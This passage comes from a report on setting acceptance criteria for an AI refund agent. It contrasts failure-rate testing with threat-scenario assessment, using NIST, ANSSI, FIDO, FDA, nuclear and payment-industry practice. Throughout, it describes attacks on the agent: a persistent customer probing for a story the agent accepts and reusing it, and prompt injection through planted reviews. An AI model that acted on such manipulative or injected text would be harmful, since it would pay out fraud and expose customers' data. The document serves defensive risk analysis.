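The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Rev. 1, 2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more explicit about the evidence. It points out that the same event, such as a server going offline, can result from a hostile flood of traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Assessors estimate the likelihood of mistakes, faults and power cuts from historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. For hostile acts, they typically base the estimate on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting.

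In either case the assessor estimates, for a stated period such as the next year, how likely the event is to begin and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun. The overall likelihood combines the two. For an attack on the refund agent, the assessor estimates how likely somebody is to try and how likely the attempt is to succeed, and attack tests provide evidence only about the chance of success.

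Past failures are little help in predicting what an adversary will do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example that helps explain why. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents, so that the recipient can detect errors caused by a noisy line. Past error rates are a good guide to how often noise will get past this check. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so the recipient won't detect the change. To prevent this, the sender has to compute the checksum with a secret key. The protection then depends on whether the adversary can get the key, which can't be estimated from records of line noise.

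*EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets out a method that the agency describes as compliant with ISO/IEC 27005. An organisation using the method handles accidents and the most common attacks through a baseline of standard security measures, and reserves scenarios for deliberate attacks, especially targeted or sophisticated ones. If the gaps in the baseline are too large, ANSSI advises closing them first, since there is little point in studying sophisticated attackers while ordinary ones can get in.

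The method has five workshops. In the first, participants agree on what they want to protect, how bad each feared event would be, and who will accept the residual risk. In the second, they list possible attackers and their aims, and rate each pair of attacker and aim by the attacker's motivation, resources and activity in the field. Three to six pairs are usually enough. In the third, they sketch the paths each attacker could take, including through suppliers. In the fourth, they work out the technical steps and rate the likelihood of success from V1 (the attacker has little chance of succeeding) to V4 (the attacker is certain to succeed). The last workshop deals with treatment and residual risk.

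ANSSI illustrates this with a fictional vaccine maker whose IT supplier has extensive access to its systems and weak security. A competitor could steal the company's research through the supplier. The assessors rate this path V4 based on the supplier's access and weak security, not on a count of past thefts.

NIST includes the attacker's motive in the likelihood, while participants in ANSSI's method use it mainly to choose which attackers to study. They then use the V scale to describe how likely those attackers are to succeed.

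### The refund agent assessed twice

The refund agent has already passed its assessment by failure rate, on the strength of 30,000 test conversations without an improper refund.

The retailer sets a different criterion in advance for an assessment by threat scenario. If an attack is likely to succeed, the retailer will tolerate it only if a single attack cannot cost more than £2,000. An attack that could cost more must be unlikely to succeed (V1 on ANSSI's scale). In the scenario assessed here, a person talks to the agent until he finds a story it accepts, then uses that story 300 times from new accounts.

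This person has an obvious motive, needs patience but no special skill, and can open the chat window like anyone else. Suppose testers with the same access and up to 50 chances to revise their approach obtained an improper refund in 12 of 40 test scenarios. An attacker needs only one of those 12, so the retailer rates his success as very likely (V3). The attack would cost the retailer £27,000, and at that likelihood the agent fails the risk acceptance criteria.

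Both assessments of the agent are correct. The failure rate reflects how often honest customers accidentally send an input that makes the agent fail, whereas the scenario assumes somebody sends it on purpose. The consequence also rises from £40 to £27,000, because the scenario includes all 300 uses.

The retailer now treats the risk by setting the payment system to refer any refund above £150 to staff and to pay at most ten refunds a day without proof of damage. It also has an employee check each day's batch. If the employee notices the repeated story on the first day, the attack costs at most £1,500, and the scenario meets the criterion even though the attacker is as likely to succeed as before. If the employee takes a week to notice, the maximum is £10,500 and the scenario no longer meets the criterion. An attacker who forges the proof of damage gets round the daily limit, so the retailer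 has to assess that scenario separately.

An agent can also fail on its failure rate when the threat from attackers is low. Suppose the agent pays a refund twice whenever the warehouse's stock system responds too slowly, which happens in one conversation in 2,000. That makes 50 improper refunds a month and costs £2,000, five times the limit, so the agent fails. But customers can neither cause the delay nor see it. A person trying to exploit it could only keep asking for refunds, and at £40 a time would earn an average of two pence per conversation. The threat assessment would rate this attack as hardly worth attempting, but the retailer still needs to fix the fault.

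### Comparing the two kinds of acceptance

The two approaches differ on more than the verdict.

| | Acceptance by failure rate | Acceptance by threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One conversation from ordinary traffic | One scenario: who acts, how, and with what result |
| Evidence | Failures counted in a random sample | Attack tests, incident reports, and judgements of motive, skill and access |
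| Who accepts | Whoever sets the limit | A named risk owner, for each risk |
| How long it lasts | Until the agent or its traffic changes | For a limited period |
| What reopens it | A new version, new traffic, or more failures than expected | The same events, and also new attack methods, abler attackers or a larger prize |

Unlike a list of scenarios, a random sample can reveal a failure that nobody thought of, provided the failure is common enough. The retailer's security team might never have considered a slow stock system, but 30,000 realistic conversations would almost certainly have revealed the double refunds.

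When an agent is judged by its failure rate, the decision to accept the risk is effectively made when somebody sets the limit, because an agent that passes the test then goes live. Security assessors often work in a similar way. ANSSI observes that acceptability usually follows directly from the level of risk, but its guide asks for a decision on each risk in light of the whole assessment. The risk owner can therefore refuse a risk that meets the criterion, for example because the people harmed would be customers who never agreed to bear it.

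If the agent and its traffic stay the same, last year's 30,000 conversations are still good evidence of its failure rate. NIST, by contrast, says any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, partly because threats change. ISO/IEC recommend a longer strategic cycle, which covers the organisation's assets and the threats to it, and a shorter operational cycle for individual scenarios. ANSSI gives three years and one year as common periods for the formal approval of an information system. ISO/IEC and ANSSI also call for updates when something important changes. ANSSI suggests that the legal department watch for new regulations and the IT department for new vulnerabilities.

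A year may be too long for an agent, because its resistance to attack can fall when attackers get a better model, even if nobody has changed the agent. A retailer that only watched for changes in its own system would miss this.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that organisations need both perspectives. They point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times. Safety work therefore usually tries to minimise the average loss, while security work tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause.

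Qi and colleagues disagree only slightly with NIST, which still assigns a likelihood to attacks. They object to estimating security failures from historical data, and NIST does not base the likelihood of hostile acts on such data either.

They also warn that an organisation can focus too much on either attacks or accidents. Training or filters that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents, so a company that judged every measure by attack tests might discard cheap and useful ones. They found the opposite problem in a 2023 technical report on a language model, which used "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, none of which concerned attacks on the model.

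The law may encourage this neglect. Qi and colleagues suggest that, in the United States, a company could be liable for harm if it had no safeguards, but perhaps not if users deliberately bypassed safeguards that followed best practice. Avoiding liability would do little to help the retailer, because it loses its own money to refund fraud.

### Whether an attack can have a probability

Specialists in terrorism risk have argued about whether the likelihood of an attack is a probability at all if it rests on judgements about an attacker's motive and skill. They question this because they have few past attacks to count and their opponents can adapt.

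In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods as one useful set of tools for assessing terrorism risk. The case for these methods starts from the idea that a probability can express how strongly an informed person expects something to happen, as well as how often it happens. Experts can give such estimates for an attack just as they do for an accident that has never occurred. A government that guards one airport more heavily than another has already decided which is more at risk, even if it refuses to give a number. Stating the number at least gives critics something to challenge.

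Brown and Cox objected in 2011 that terrorists, unlike storms or worn valves, can gather information before they decide what to do. Even unbiased, well-calibrated experts may give a misleading number, because the attacker knows something they don't. Suppose there are ten ways to deceive the refund agent, and experts rightly give each a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. A customer who tries one at random has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can test all ten and then use one that works has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10).

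Acting on a risk assessment can also make a correct estimate wrong. If the retailer judges refund fraud likely and voucher fraud unlikely, it will spend its budget on protecting refunds. An attacker who finds refunds well guarded may then turn to vouchers. NIST calls this threat shifting, in which attackers may wait, choose another target, add resources or change their method. It acknowledges that their responses are not always predictable.

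Adversarial risk analysis, which statisticians proposed at around the same time, tries to meet this objection by modelling the attacker's choice. The defender estimates what the attacker stands to gain and what an attack would cost, and states how unsure he is about these amounts. He then works out how likely the attacker is to think an attack worthwhile, instead of guessing the probability of an attack directly.

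Suppose the retailer thinks an attacker would put his chance of finding a story that works at one in five. It also thinks the search would take time worth between £50 and £450 to him, with every amount in that range equally likely. If a working story is worth £27,000, he expects to gain £5,400 and will attack whatever the search costs. If the daily limit reduces the story's value to £1,500, he expects to gain £300 and will attack only if the search costs less than that, which has a probability of 62.5%. Allowing four refunds a day without proof instead of ten lowers the probability to 17.5%, so the estimate now accounts for how the attacker responds to the defence.

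But this method replaces one guess with several, and the result depends heavily on them. The journalists who broke the newsroom's vending agent were competing with each other, not seeking profit, so a model based on money would have predicted their behaviour badly. An attacker may also anticipate the retailer's reasoning, and the retailer may anticipate that in turn, so the modeller has to decide how many of these steps to include. Brown and Cox recommended robust decision analysis, which looks for defences that work acceptably across a range of possible attack probabilities.

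Their advice seems sounder for deciding whether to accept an agent, but it does not require giving up probabilities. Attack tests can estimate the chance that a given kind of attacker who tries will succeed. The chance that anybody tries is much harder to know, and it can jump overnight if somebody posts a working input online. An owner who accepts the £27,000 scenario because an attack seems unlikely is therefore relying on the least reliable number in the assessment. The retailer can instead assume that the attack will come and ask whether it could afford the loss. With the daily limit and a prompt check, the loss would be £1,500, which it could afford.

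The same weakness affects ANSSI's method at an earlier stage, where a low estimate of interest can remove a threat from the detailed study. In the vaccine example, the participants set aside a criminal who threatens to tamper with vaccines for ransom because they judge him less relevant than the others, so they never rate how easily he would succeed. Management does ask for the threat to be kept under watch.

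### Judgements that are hard to check

Anyone with the test set can rerun the retailer's 30,000 conversations and recount the failures. A judgement that attackers are only moderately motivated is much harder to check, because nobody can observe their motives. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise, and that they reflect the subjectivity of the data and the skill of the people who do them.

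The scales add to the problem because V1 to V4 are ranks, and the step from V1 to V2 may not be as large as the step from V3 to V4. Multiplying one of these ranks by a severity rank therefore gives a number without a clear meaning. Broad categories also hide differences. If the retailer put all losses between £5,000 and £50,000 into one class, a tenfold increase in damage might not change the result.

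These judgements are easy to skew. Suppose the manager who owns the refund risk wants the agent to go live before Christmas, so he argues that only an expert, rather than a patient customer, could find a story that works. If the assessors agree, V3 becomes V1 and the £27,000 attack meets the criterion, although neither the agent nor its customers have changed. People can also skew a failure rate, for instance by choosing easy test conversations, but an outsider can discover this by reading them.

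In ANSSI's own example, some of these adjustments happen openly. The vaccine maker's university partners and chemical suppliers have scores in the zone that calls for control, but the project manager leaves both out of the attack scenarios after talking to the security officer. A footnote explains that those in charge of a project may set aside a threat for contextual or political reasons.

The IT supplier is a more serious case. ANSSI recommends three classes of risk. An organisation can accept a low risk as it stands and tolerate a medium one under supervision. A high risk is unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce it quickly or refuse all or part of the activity. The vaccine maker's management keeps a high residual risk from its IT supplier because the supplier resists changing how it works. Management considers buying a stake in the supplier or replacing it, which may be sensible,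 but until the risk is reduced it remains unacceptable on the company's own scale.

Both agencies recommend recording the reasons for each rating. NIST expects this to help different experts reach the same result from the same data, and ANSSI wants the reasons available for the next review. ANSSI also warns against lowering a rating because of a measure that is not yet in place. Written reasons make a distorted judgement easier to spot, but they do not correct it. Attack tests do more, because they provide evidence of how much skill an attack takes. If a tester with no special training obtained an improper refund in an afternoon, the manager can no longer claim that the attack requires an expert.

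## How other industries set separate limits for accident and attack

Several industries have dealt with both accidents and attacks for decades, and most set a separate limit for each. Makers of biometric locks, medical devices and safes, operators of nuclear sites, and card payment companies all define the limit for attacks differently, depending on what they can measure and how much harm one successful attack does.

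### Biometric locks

A phone that unlocks by face recognition can open for the wrong person because a stranger happens to look enough like the owner, or because somebody holds up a fake, such as a photograph. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, certifies such locks under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which limit each kind of error separately. The false accept rate is the share of attempts in which the lock accepts a stranger who presents his own face or finger without trying to deceive it. For fakes, the requirements limit the share of attempts with any one kind of fake that the lock accepts, a measure taken from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing biometric systems against fakes.

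At the highest certification level for locks on personal devices, a lock may accept strangers at most once in 10,000 tries and each kind of fake at most 7% of the time. If a lock only just meets both limits and allows five tries, a thief who uses his own face has about a one in 2,000 chance of getting in. If he has a fake and his tries are independent, his chance is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. At lower levels, where the limit for fakes is 15%, his chance with a fake is about 56%.

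Nobody could have worked out the second limit from the first. A lock that compares the shapes of faces very precisely but cannot distinguish a face from a photograph might accept only one stranger in a million and still open every time for a good photograph of its owner. A stricter comparison would not help, because the photograph shows the right face. FIDO warns that the false accept rate does not measure how a lock would behave under a dedicated attack.

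FIDO's document contradicts itself about which levels require the limit of one in 10,000. Its summary table says levels 1+ and 2+, but its text says levels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because a level 2 test can be too small to show a rate that low. Testers compare each person's stored data with everyone else's, and level 2 requires only 25 people, who make 300 pairs. FIDO uses 80% confidence, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes 1.61, and 300 pairs without an error show only that the rate is below about one in 186. The "plus" levels require 245 people, who make 29,890 pairs, enough to show a rate below one in 10,000. On this reading, a level's number sets the limit for fakes and its plus sign sets the limit for strangers, so a lock can do well on one and poorly on the other.

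A laboratory tests resistance to fakes by making 14 kinds of fake for each of 15 people and trying each fake ten times. Each kind therefore gets 150 tries, and the 7% limit allows ten of them to succeed. All ten could involve the same person, so a lock could pass even though one kind of fake opens it every time for one person in 15, and a cap on tries would not protect that person. Even if the tries were independent, ten successes in 150 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 11%.

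For remote checks, which compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, FIDO adds a limit of 4% across all kinds of fake together. If 13 kinds never worked and one worked half the time, the overall rate would be 75 successes in 2,100 attempts, or 3.6%. The system would meet the overall limit but fail the 7% limit for that one kind. A tester who reported only the overall rate would miss the fake that an attacker would most likely choose.

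FIDO also states how capable an attacker it assumes in these tests. A layman can make a level A fake in less than a day with standard equipment, and a proficient person can make a level B fake in less than a week. Half of the level B fakes must be tailored to the technology under test. The tests exclude level C fakes, which take experts more than a week to make. FIDO expects to revise these levels as knowledge of how to make fakes spreads.

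Google made a similar change to the rules for Android phones. According to SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security*, Google's engineers added metrics for fakes and impersonation in Android 8.1 because the older error rates did not account for an active attacker. Android then gave weaker biometrics fewer privileges, such as requiring a PIN or a stronger biometric after four hours without use. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics objected in 2023 that even the strongest class could accept up to 7% of fakes, and said the limit should be closer to 1%. At 1%, a thief with five independent tries would still have about a 5% chance of unlocking the phone.

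A lock that never opens would resist every fake, so FIDO also limits how often a lock may reject its owner, to 5% or 7% depending on the level. The 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 30107-3 emphasizes a measure that combines accepted fakes with rejected owners (Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*). An agent likewise needs a check on how often it refuses legitimate requests.

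Companies that use agents could copy the separate limit for each kind of attack, the stated level of attacker and the link between resistance and privileges. The 7% limit does not transfer to agents, because a fake face opens only one person's phone, and a thief who wants to open another has to steal that phone and make another fake. A message that tricks an agent can work from any account and is free to copy. A cap on tries also protects both phones and agents less than it appears to. FIDO allows five tries in a remote face check, but it assumes that an attacker can easily buy a sample of a certified device and practise on it. An attacker can get round a cap on an agent in the same way, by practising through other accounts.

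### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers usually rate a safety risk by how severe and how probable the harm is. For cybersecurity, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to assess exploitability instead of probability (Censinet's *FDA cybersecurity guidance*). Exploitability is how easily an adversary of stated skill, access and means could use a weakness. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), mainly updated references to the rules on quality management and kept the core expectations of the 2025 version, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA cybersecurity premarket submission deficiencies*.

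The reason for the change is that past failures are little help in predicting attacks. If an infusion pump has a software flaw that lets anyone on the hospital's network change the dose, and nobody has used it yet, an estimate based on repair records would put the probability of an attack near zero. Cybermed's *Complete guide to FDA cybersecurity risk assessment*, a vendor's summary, says that the 2025 guidance emphasised that traditional safety methods do not deal adequately with such threats. It advises manufacturers to treat known vulnerabilities as foreseeable risks rather than unlikely events.

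The manufacturer no longer has to guess whether anybody will attack the pump, but it still has to judge how likely an attacker is to succeed. Censinet even defines exploitability as a kind of likelihood.

The FDA gives no numerical limit for exploitability. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance does not mandate specific technical measures, although it recommends designing the system so that weaknesses are harder to exploit. Two reviewers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same medical device. The FDA can still enforce its requirements for evidence. Since March 2023, manufacturers have had to submit, among other documents, a list of the device's software components and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale.

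The owner of an agent can apply the same reasoning to a failing input that somebody has already found, but the agent is harder to repair than the pump. Engineers can usually correct a flaw in conventional software and send out an update. Nobody has a full list of the inputs that make an agent fail, and after it is trained to resist one wording, similar wordings may still work.

### Nuclear sites

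For accidents, US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one case of severe core damage per reactor in 10,000 years of operation. For attacks, the site has to withstand a defined adversary, called the design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* describes it as a statement of the capabilities of insiders and outsiders who might try to remove nuclear material, among other things. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one design basis threat for sabotage that would release radiation and another for the theft of material that could be used in weapons. Once a regulator has defined the adversary, an operator can plan and test its defences without estimating how often such an adversary will attack.

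The state decides how strong this adversary is. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out a procedure for this. Officials start with a national assessment of threats, including computer attacks, and keep those relevant to nuclear security. They list the remaining adversaries' attributes, such as numbers, weapons, skills and access to inside help. They then adjust this profile for policy reasons and adapt it to particular sites.

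The policy adjustment is useful because a site that had to resist every conceivable attacker could never open. According to the IAEA's *Design basis threat helps strengthen physical protection systems*, defining the adversary helps make protection effective without overdesigning it. But the adjustment is also the easiest step to abuse. If a government reduced the assumed number of attackers from eight to four because defending against eight would cost operators too much, every site would appear safer even though the threat had not changed.

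An attack can still exceed the design basis threat, and a plant's passing a test against eight attackers does not show that it could stop 20. Someone has to be responsible for the remaining risk. In the United States, nuclear plant operators do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, because the government is responsible for that.

A written description of the adversary would help with agents too. Without one, a developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a tester can always imagine a stronger attacker. But a description for an agent would need details that a nuclear regulator can leave out, such as how many attempts the attacker gets and which AI model he uses. An attacker could rehearse against an agent hundreds of times, and 1,000 strangers could repeat a successful attack the next day, neither of which is true of an armed attack on a nuclear plant.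 A yearly review of threats, like the NRC's, would also be too slow for agents. And a company can't call on the army when its agent meets a stronger attacker than it planned for, so it needs to know in advance how much that attacker could take.

### Safes and the effort of an attacker

Safes have separate ratings for fire and burglary. A fire rating shows how long a safe protects a given type of contents, such as two hours for paper. A burglary rating shows how many minutes a safe withstood attack with particular tools. The burglary classes in UL 687, a standard from the US testing organisation UL (2009), range from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. TL-15 covers 15 minutes of attack with tools on the door and front face, and TXTL-60X6 covers an hour of attack with tools, torches and explosives on the door and body.

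According to Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, a safe earns the TL-30 label if testers cannot open the door or cut a hole of a set size through the front within 30 minutes. The testers have the manufacturer's drawings and can take a safe apart before the test to see how it works. They stop the clock whenever the tool comes off the safe, so a real burglary would take longer.

The label includes no estimate of how likely a burglary is, but the buyer can compare the safe's rated time with how long the police take to answer an alarm. If they arrive within 20 minutes, a TL-30 safe, which is rated for 30 minutes, should hold out against one of the tested attacks. It offers little protection if there is no alarm and the shop is closed for the weekend.

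Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed a similar measure for computers. Reliability theory asks how long a system runs before it fails. They replaced time with the effort an attacker spends, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort can include money, hours, experience and skill, as well as practice on a different system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security is the probability that it withstands an effort of e:

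R(e) = P(E > e)

The attack tests on agents roughly estimate this function when they measure resistance after k attempts, counting effort in attempts.

In the simplest case, every hour of attack has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the rate of breaches per hour of effort. If testers attack an agent for 30 hours without success, the rule of three again gives a 95% upper bound on λ of 3/30, or one breach per ten hours. To support a claim of 1,000 hours per breach, they would need 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks.

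Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attacks follow this simple pattern. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as those ideas run out. But they also learn about the system, which should raise their chance of success. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody knew. It was also unclear whether a system must eventually fail under unlimited effort. Because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones, Littlewood and colleagues expected that security would never have the fixed operational profile that reliability estimates depend on.

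It is also unclear how to add up the efforts of several attackers. In the simple formula, 60 people who each spend half an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends 30 hours. But the 60 are much less dangerous if they all try the same few obvious tricks, and may be more dangerous if they share what they learn. Littlewood and colleagues point out that even failed attempts can be valuable. Someone who has tried most of the possible passwords without success can sell the list to another attacker, who then has fewer left to try.

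The owner doesn't know what the attacker will try and may never notice some breaches, while the attacker doesn't know what will work. Because the two sides know different things, Littlewood and colleagues treated each side's probabilities as that side's beliefs. They admitted that they were far from a theory that could put a number on a particular system's security, and recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches to learn from. They were also not sure that their doubts were decisive, because ordinary use produces unforeseen inputs too.

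*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards. The problem was still unsolved when LAAS-CNRS, a French research laboratory, later presented a project to collect data about real attacks. Its slides list plausible attack rates and distributions of effort among the things the researchers did not expect to obtain.

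Effort is still a useful unit for agents. The test result "no improper refund in 200 hours of work by two experienced testers" is more informative than "secure", and readers can compare the cost of those hours with what an attacker stands to gain. But a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe needs about as long to open the next, while someone who spends 200 hours finding a message that makes an agent pay can use it again in a minute. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some weaknesses allow many breaches to follow the first with little effort. Making the first breach difficult therefore protects the owner only if it deters the attacker altogether or if the owner notices the breach quickly.

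### Card payments

Card payment regulators accept a failure rate under attack. In the European Union, payment providers normally have to use strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. A provider may skip this step for a remote payment if its fraud rate is no higher than a reference rate, the payment is below a threshold, and an automatic check at the moment of payment finds nothing suspicious. The fraud rate covers unauthorised and fraudulent payments. Accidents, such as a provider sending a payment to the wrong account, fall under separate rules.

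The table gives the reference rates from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017). The last column shows the card rate multiplied by the largest payment allowed at that rate. EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on new payment rules in November 2025, so the figures may change.

| Largest payment | Reference rate, cards | Reference rate, credit transfers | Card rate × largest payment |
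|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

The permitted fraud rate falls as payments get larger, and at €500 it falls faster than the amount rises. The average loss on the largest card payments therefore stays at a few cents. A provider cannot use this exemption for payments above €500, however low its fraud rate is.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) specifies how to calculate the fraud rate in its chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*. The provider divides the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over the past 90 days. It counts fraud even if it has recovered the money, and auditors check the result. The regulation also requires providers that use these exemptions to monitor their fraud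 data at least quarterly.

Counting fraud this way leaves two gaps. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a consultancy's post on the draft rules, points out that a rate based on value can stay low despite many small frauds. The rate also combines payments made with and without strong authentication, as the EBA, the EU's banking authority, confirms. Suppose a provider skips strong authentication for 20% of its payments by value, and fraud on the other 80% is 0.02%. Fraud on the 20% could then reach 0.22%, nearly four times the reference rate, while the overall rate stayed at 0.06%. A company that pooled its agent's failures with those of its careful human staff would hide the agent's weakness in the same way.

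A limit of this kind works against adversaries because it is based on measured losses instead of a forecast. Criminals attack the system every day, and the provider counts what they steal. If they find a better method, the fraud rate rises. According to Consult Hyperion, a provider that exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption and has to authenticate its customers again. The provider therefore always has a safer procedure to return to.

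This would be too slow if losses were large. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments a quarter and is allowed fraud of 0.06%, or €60,000. If a new method of attack raises the rate to 0.5%, criminals take €500,000 a quarter, and the provider could lose €1 million before it has to stop. It will usually act sooner, because under EU law the provider that chose not to require strong authentication generally bears the loss, not the customer. Each loss is also small, and money can fully compensate the victim.

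An agent that issues small refunds could meet most of these conditions. It makes many similar payments, the company that runs it bears the loss, and staff can take over if fraud rises. The main obstacle is measuring the fraud. Cardholders have good reason to report payments they did not make, but a customer who has talked an agent into an improper refund will not report it. The company would have to look for such refunds itself, for instance by having staff check a random sample, and the measured rate would include only the fraud they recognised. A tolerated rate is much harder to defend for an agent that can disclose customers' addresses, because compensation cannot make a leaked address private again.

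## Acceptance targets for an agent under attack

The retailer can combine these industries' practices into one criterion for its refund agent, with five parts: a failure rate for ordinary use, a required resistance to a named attacker, a comparison of the attacker's cost with his gain, a limit on the loss if he succeeds, and an owner and expiry date for the approval. The amounts are again invented.

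### The failure rate for ordinary use

The retailer keeps its limit of one improper refund in 10,000 conversations and its test of 30,000 conversations. In the approval document, it should state that the limit applies only to customers who are not trying to cause a failure. If it just describes the agent as "99.99% reliable", somebody will eventually quote that figure in a discussion about fraud, where it doesn't apply.

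Staff still have to count accidents and attacks separately after launch. If a thief talks the agent into 180 refunds in one month and staff add them to the ten accidental ones, the failure rate appears to jump to 19 in 10,000. Developers might then spend weeks looking for a fault in ordinary conversations, where nothing has changed.

### Naming the attacker and counting his attempts

Nuclear regulators describe the adversary that a site must withstand, and the retailer needs a similar description. The retailer's attacker is a customer without inside knowledge. He has 20 accounts, writes his messages with the best openly available language model, keeps notes on what worked and revises his approach after each refusal. The description excludes dishonest employees and anyone who breaks into the payment system, so the retailer must address them separately.

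The number of attempts, k, follows from how exposed the agent is. Count one chat session, with a maximum length, as one attempt. If each account can open five sessions a day, and staff take three days to notice the probing and block the accounts, then

k = 5 sessions × 20 accounts × 3 days = 300

The retailer influences all three numbers. If visitors can discuss refunds before they log in, the number of sessions is unlimited, and so is k. If staff take two weeks to notice, k is 1,400. If an account costs £2, an attacker can buy 200 of them for £400 and make 3,000 attempts in three days. The limit of 20 accounts is therefore realistic only if each account requires something scarce, such as a paid and delivered order. The three days are a guess until the retailer stages its own probing and times how long its staff take to react.

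Testers then take 100 scenarios and make up to 300 attempts at each, revising the attack as they go. That could take 30,000 sessions, as many as the test of ordinary use, but the result describes only 100 scenarios. If no attack succeeds, then by the rule of three this attacker might still succeed in up to about 3% of similar scenarios. To show a rate below 1%, the testers would need 300 scenarios and up to 90,000 sessions.

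The 3% applies only to the attacker described. An attacker with 3,000 attempts or a better model might succeed much more often. Many successes in Google DeepMind's test came late, so the retailer's testers should continue well past 300 attempts on some scenarios to see whether more attacks succeed.

Acceptance targets should depend on the attacker's goal. No training will prevent every refund based on a convincing lie, so the retailer might accept improper refunds in up to 10 of 100 scenarios, but require every attack to fail in 100 scenarios where the attacker wants another customer's data or a payment to a different card.

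With a target of 10 in 100, an attacker's chance of getting money can be higher than 10%, because he can switch stories until he finds a weak scenario. But higher resistance makes him fail more often before he finds one, and staff can notice those failures.

### Comparing the attacker's cost with his gain

If the attacker automates his search, he might spend £40 on twenty accounts at £2 each and £30 on the language model for 300 sessions at 10p each, a total of £70. If he finds a working story and uses it 300 times, he takes the £27,000 calculated earlier. Even with only a 3% chance of success, he would expect to take £810. An agent could therefore pass the resistance test without a single attack succeeding and still be well worth attacking.

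If the retailer capped the total he could take at £1,500, a 3% chance of taking it would be worth £45 to him, which is less than he spends. A cap can therefore deter attackers as well as limit losses.

This comparison should only make the retailer more cautious. If the attack is profitable, the retailer should assume it will happen. If not, the retailer can give it a lower priority but cannot dismiss it, because some attackers are not after profit and the cost of automated sessions may fall.

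### Assuming that the attack succeeds

The fourth part covers what an attacker can take once he controls the agent. This matters because developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by David C, a technical director there. In SQL injection, an attacker smuggles commands into a database through something like a web form. Developers can prevent this completely because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation to enforce.

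David C concludes that risk owners must treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. He advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. He also recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

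A customer may view his own order and request a refund, but he may not approve it himself. Once the agent has read his message, it should be able to do no more than he can. The payment system then decides whether to pay, within hard limits that the retailer sets there and that apply whatever the model writes.

The payment system refunds each order only once, only to the card used for the purchase, and never for more than the price. It releases money automatically when the warehouse scans a returned item. Photographs and documents go to an employee, so a forged document alone can no longer trigger a payment. For other claims, such as a missing parcel, the retailer keeps its earlier limits of £150 per refund and ten refunds a day, and applies the daily limit across all accounts.

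Those limits still allow a loss of £1,500 a day, because thieves choose expensive orders. But if honest refunds average £40, ten of them come to only £400, so the retailer can add a total limit of £500 a day. This will rarely affect honest customers but cuts the amount a thief can take each day by two thirds.

A separate login system identifies the customer, and the agent's session can open only that customer's records. Emails go only to the address on the order, so a planted review could still make the agent give bad advice but could not make it leak the order history.

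### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick check for dangerous combinations of agent properties. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside. Meta's example of an agent with all three is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with human approval.

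The refund agent has all three, so under this rule it should not issue refunds unsupervised. The retailer could instead have the agent read the customer's story and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software, which never sees the story, would then look up the order and apply the refund rules. This prevents an instruction hidden in the story from reaching the payment tool, but a false reason can still get through, so the retailer still needs the daily limit.

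The rule is only a first check. A diagram in Conffab's repost, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. An agent that reads reviews and private records but cannot act can still mislead its user. In the tests on web pages, misleading the user was the easier goal for attackers.

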